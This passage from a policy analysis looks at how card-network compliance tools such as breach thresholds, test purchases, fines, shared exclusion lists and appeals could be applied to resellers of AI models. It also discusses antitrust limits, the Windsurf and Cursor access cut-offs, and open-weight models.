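| 10 million | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A monthly limit would therefore punish small resellers mainly for being small. It would also flag many honest companies. Suppose 1,000 resellers each handle a million requests a month, and 950 have the honest rate of 2 per million while 50 are lax and have a rate of 8. In a typical month, about 50 honest resellers and 45 lax ones would reach the limit, so more than half of the warnings would go to honest companies. If the programme judged quarterly totals, it would catch about 49 of the lax resellers and only one or two honest ones, but a lax reseller would have up to three months before anyone acted.

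Visa protects small merchants by ignoring any with fewer than 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. An AI programme couldn't copy that number, because at 5 breaches per million requests a reseller would need 300 million requests a month to reach it. A minimum of 10 breaches would protect an honest reseller with a million requests a month almost completely, but a lax reseller of the same size would also fall below it in about 72% of months.

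Real breaches also come in clusters, which makes things worse for small resellers because one person who tries five jailbreaks in an afternoon could use up the reseller's allowance for the month. Counting the users responsible would be better than counting requests, but it works only if the reseller labels its users honestly.

The limit of 5 per million requests would need to count only confirmed cases, because a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests produces about 1,000 false alarms per million. Somebody would have to check each flag before it counted. At $2 a review, that would cost about $2,000 per million requests.

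### Resellers that never look

If the programme relied on resellers' own reports, it would reward those that don't monitor their customers, because they would have no breaches to report. Suppose two resellers each have 8 real breaches per million requests. One monitors carefully, finds 6 of them and exceeds the programme's limit, while the other doesn't monitor, finds none and appears to have a perfect record.

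The cloud platform's own detectors can correct some of this where the misuse is visible in the text. For the rest, somebody has to test the resellers. Suppose testers pose as customers and send 40 forbidden requests through each one. The careful reseller catches 30, or 75%, and dividing its 6 reported breaches by 0.75 gives the true figure of 8. A third reseller catches only 5, or 12.5%, and reports 1 breach per million. Dividing 1 by 0.125 also gives 8, so its good record reflects poor detection. This method can't produce an estimate for the reseller that catches nothing, but failing all 40 tests is reason enough to act.

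With only 40 tests, these estimates would be rough. Resellers would also try to spot the testers, as sellers of counterfeit goods learned to spot undercover buyers. Outsiders have done most of this kind of testing. PIRG questioned the Kumma bear as a child might, and academics bought access from unofficial services to check which models those services were really selling. Neither model developers nor cloud platforms appear to have a public programme of test purchases.

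### Penalties, and credit for good practice

OpenAI's penalties already come in steps, from delaying one answer to cutting off a whole organisation. When customers with zero data retention (ZDR) use its hacking models, OpenAI can also stop a suspicious request immediately, even partway through an answer.

OpenAI has no fine between a warning and a ban. An AI programme could hold a deposit from each registered reseller, like a merchant's reserve, and deduct fines from it. This would also help collect fines from resellers that couldn't otherwise pay. Visa doesn't fine a first breach in 12 months, and a similar rule would spare most of the honest resellers in the example.

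Mastercard's discount for using a registered monitoring firm has no close equivalent either. The nearest thing is OpenAI's willingness to block one user instead of the whole organisation when an app labels its users. That rewards a company for making itself easier to police, but not for finding breaches. A programme could reward finding them by not counting any breach that the reseller found, stopped and reported before anyone else noticed. The careful reseller in the testing example would then have only the two breaches it missed counted against it.

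### Sharing the names of wrongdoers

The closest thing to a shared exclusion list is the information-sharing agreement of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's six members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed it in March 2025. The three big cloud companies are represented, but resellers are not.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits what members may share to three categories: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats to the models themselves, and dangerous capabilities. The threats category can include "potential threat actors", so one member could warn the others about an organisation it had caught. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which include profiling such actors and improving detection.

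Members have used the agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and describes a planned trial of sharing information with AI companies outside the Forum. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that three members also used the agreement to detect distillation that breaks their terms.

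Unlike businesses that use Mastercard's MATCH file, Forum members don't have to report customers they ban or check each other's warnings before accepting new ones. Ordinary fraud, such as the fake delivery notices, is also outside the Forum's scope. The US government has planned a separate centre for sharing information about AI security threats, which Cybersecurity Dive reported was still in development in February 2026.

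### What antitrust law allows

A model developer can run most of this programme alone. It can register resellers, set thresholds and hear appeals under its own contracts. But a shared exclusion list would involve competitors acting together, and an agreement among them not to supply someone can be an illegal boycott.

That worry already limits what the Forum does. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had to be cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The uncertainty grew in late 2024, when US regulators withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask the regulators for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

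The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026, would help with part of the problem. It would protect companies that share information in good faith and only to deal with certain AI security risks. These include distillation by Chinese entities that threatens national security, and help with biological or cyber weapons. This protection doesn't extend to "boycotting". To deal with the same risks, companies could also agree to limit the use of a model, but they would first have to give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to deal with those risks.

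Under this bill, one cloud platform could probably warn another that a reseller was a front for a Chinese lab. Requiring every member to refuse that reseller would be much riskier, at least without notice to the Justice Department. A programme could avoid this problem by copying MATCH, which banks must search but which still lets them accept a merchant they find there. The bill doesn't cover ordinary scams such as fake delivery notices, so companies that pooled the names of scammers would depend on existing law.

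*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google as a supporter of the bill. Just Security's article also favours the bill, but its authors work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors. The authors argue that guidance from regulators wouldn't be enough because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who could still sue. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes one such suit, which accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers.

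A group of antitrust specialists most commonly favoured guidance over an exemption when the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked them about agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities. One contributor to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". The Trump administration dismissed AI companies' request for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown as digging a moat, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Permission to share a scammer's payment details is a much smaller request, but competitors who controlled a shared list could also use it to keep rivals out.

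### Windsurf and Cursor

AI companies have already cut off customers for competitive reasons. In June 2025, Windsurf, a start-up that makes an AI coding tool, said that Anthropic had sharply reduced its direct access to two Claude models. The press had recently reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion.

Anthropic cut off much of Windsurf's access to Claude without accusing it of misuse. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason was OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf, and said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf was still independent at the time, as far as anyone publicly knew, as van Klinken (2025) pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold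 shoulder from Anthropic (update)*. The purchase then fell through, and Google and another start-up, Cognition, divided up the company, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

A company is generally free to choose its customers, and Anthropic was open about its reasons. The case is still a warning, because the same company would also control the exclusion list. If Anthropic could have put Windsurf on a list that AWS, Google and Microsoft consulted, the start-up might have lost other suppliers too.

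In a later case, compliance and competition are harder to separate as reasons for cutting off a customer. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, another programming tool, which Elon Musk's SpaceX had just bought. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor of any breach. It gave the longest notice its contract allowed and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, and IDC (2026) suggests this may be partly because of the valuable computing power Anthropic gets from SpaceX.

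Each of these decisions may have been reasonable, but an outsider can't tell how much of OpenAI's was about compliance and how much about competition. A shared list would pass that uncertainty on to every company that used it. One safeguard would be to list customers only for a specific, documented breach of their own, which would have kept both Windsurf and Cursor off the list.

Exclusion would also fall mostly on companies that are easy to replace. Anthropic could do without Windsurf, but Kaplan said it was counting on new infrastructure from Amazon to expand its capacity. It could hardly exclude AWS, however badly AWS policed its customers. Mastercard can exclude banks more easily because few of them supply it with anything essential.

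### Appeals

Being wrongly added to a shared list could put a small reseller out of business, so appeals matter more here than for an ordinary suspension. OpenAI currently offers few ways to appeal. A customer whose access to the hacking models has been limited by mistake can ask support to restore it before the seven days are up, but OpenAI offers no such remedy for a blocked user code.

To appeal effectively, a reseller would need to know the category of the alleged breach, the date and the user code involved, so that it could find the conversation in its own records. Someone other than the company that made the entry should then decide the appeal, within a deadline short enough for the reseller to stay in business. During the appeal, the entry could be provisional, as some of Mastercard's are, and other companies could see that the reseller disputed it.

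Since these details would also help abusers avoid detection, the programme could give them in full to registered resellers with known owners and only in part to anonymous accounts. It could also delete entries after a fixed period. Judging resellers by quarterly totals would help most, because appeals are slow and expensive and it would be much better to avoid accusing 50 honest resellers a month.

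### Users who run their own models

A merchant that loses its card account can't set up its own card network, but someone who loses access to Claude can download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run. Cloud platforms can't suspend a model running on the user's own machine, and the user can remove its safety training.

The effect of exclusion therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, when the best open model was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). In the summer, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are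 catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Just Security reports that the institute's 2025 estimate was six to ten months, so the gap appears to have narrowed.

These figures are averages over tests, and a particular skill could arrive earlier or later than average. They suggest that excluding a hacker from the newest closed models delays the hacker by roughly half a year, which gives software companies useful time to fix the flaws those models find. Excluding someone who writes fake delivery notices causes no such delay.

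Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut that lead to between four and six months. The Forum's members have an interest in that claim, and Chinese labs have also made their own advances. If the claim is even partly right, stopping distillation would keep every other exclusion effective for longer, which is a good reason for a shared list to cover distillation campaigns first.

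Open models also make enforcement mistakes more harmful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming and agent tasks as the leading closed models. An honest reseller that lost access to Claude after one unlucky month could therefore move its customers to an open model on its own servers. The few abusers among them would move too, and Anthropic and AWS would no longer see their requests.
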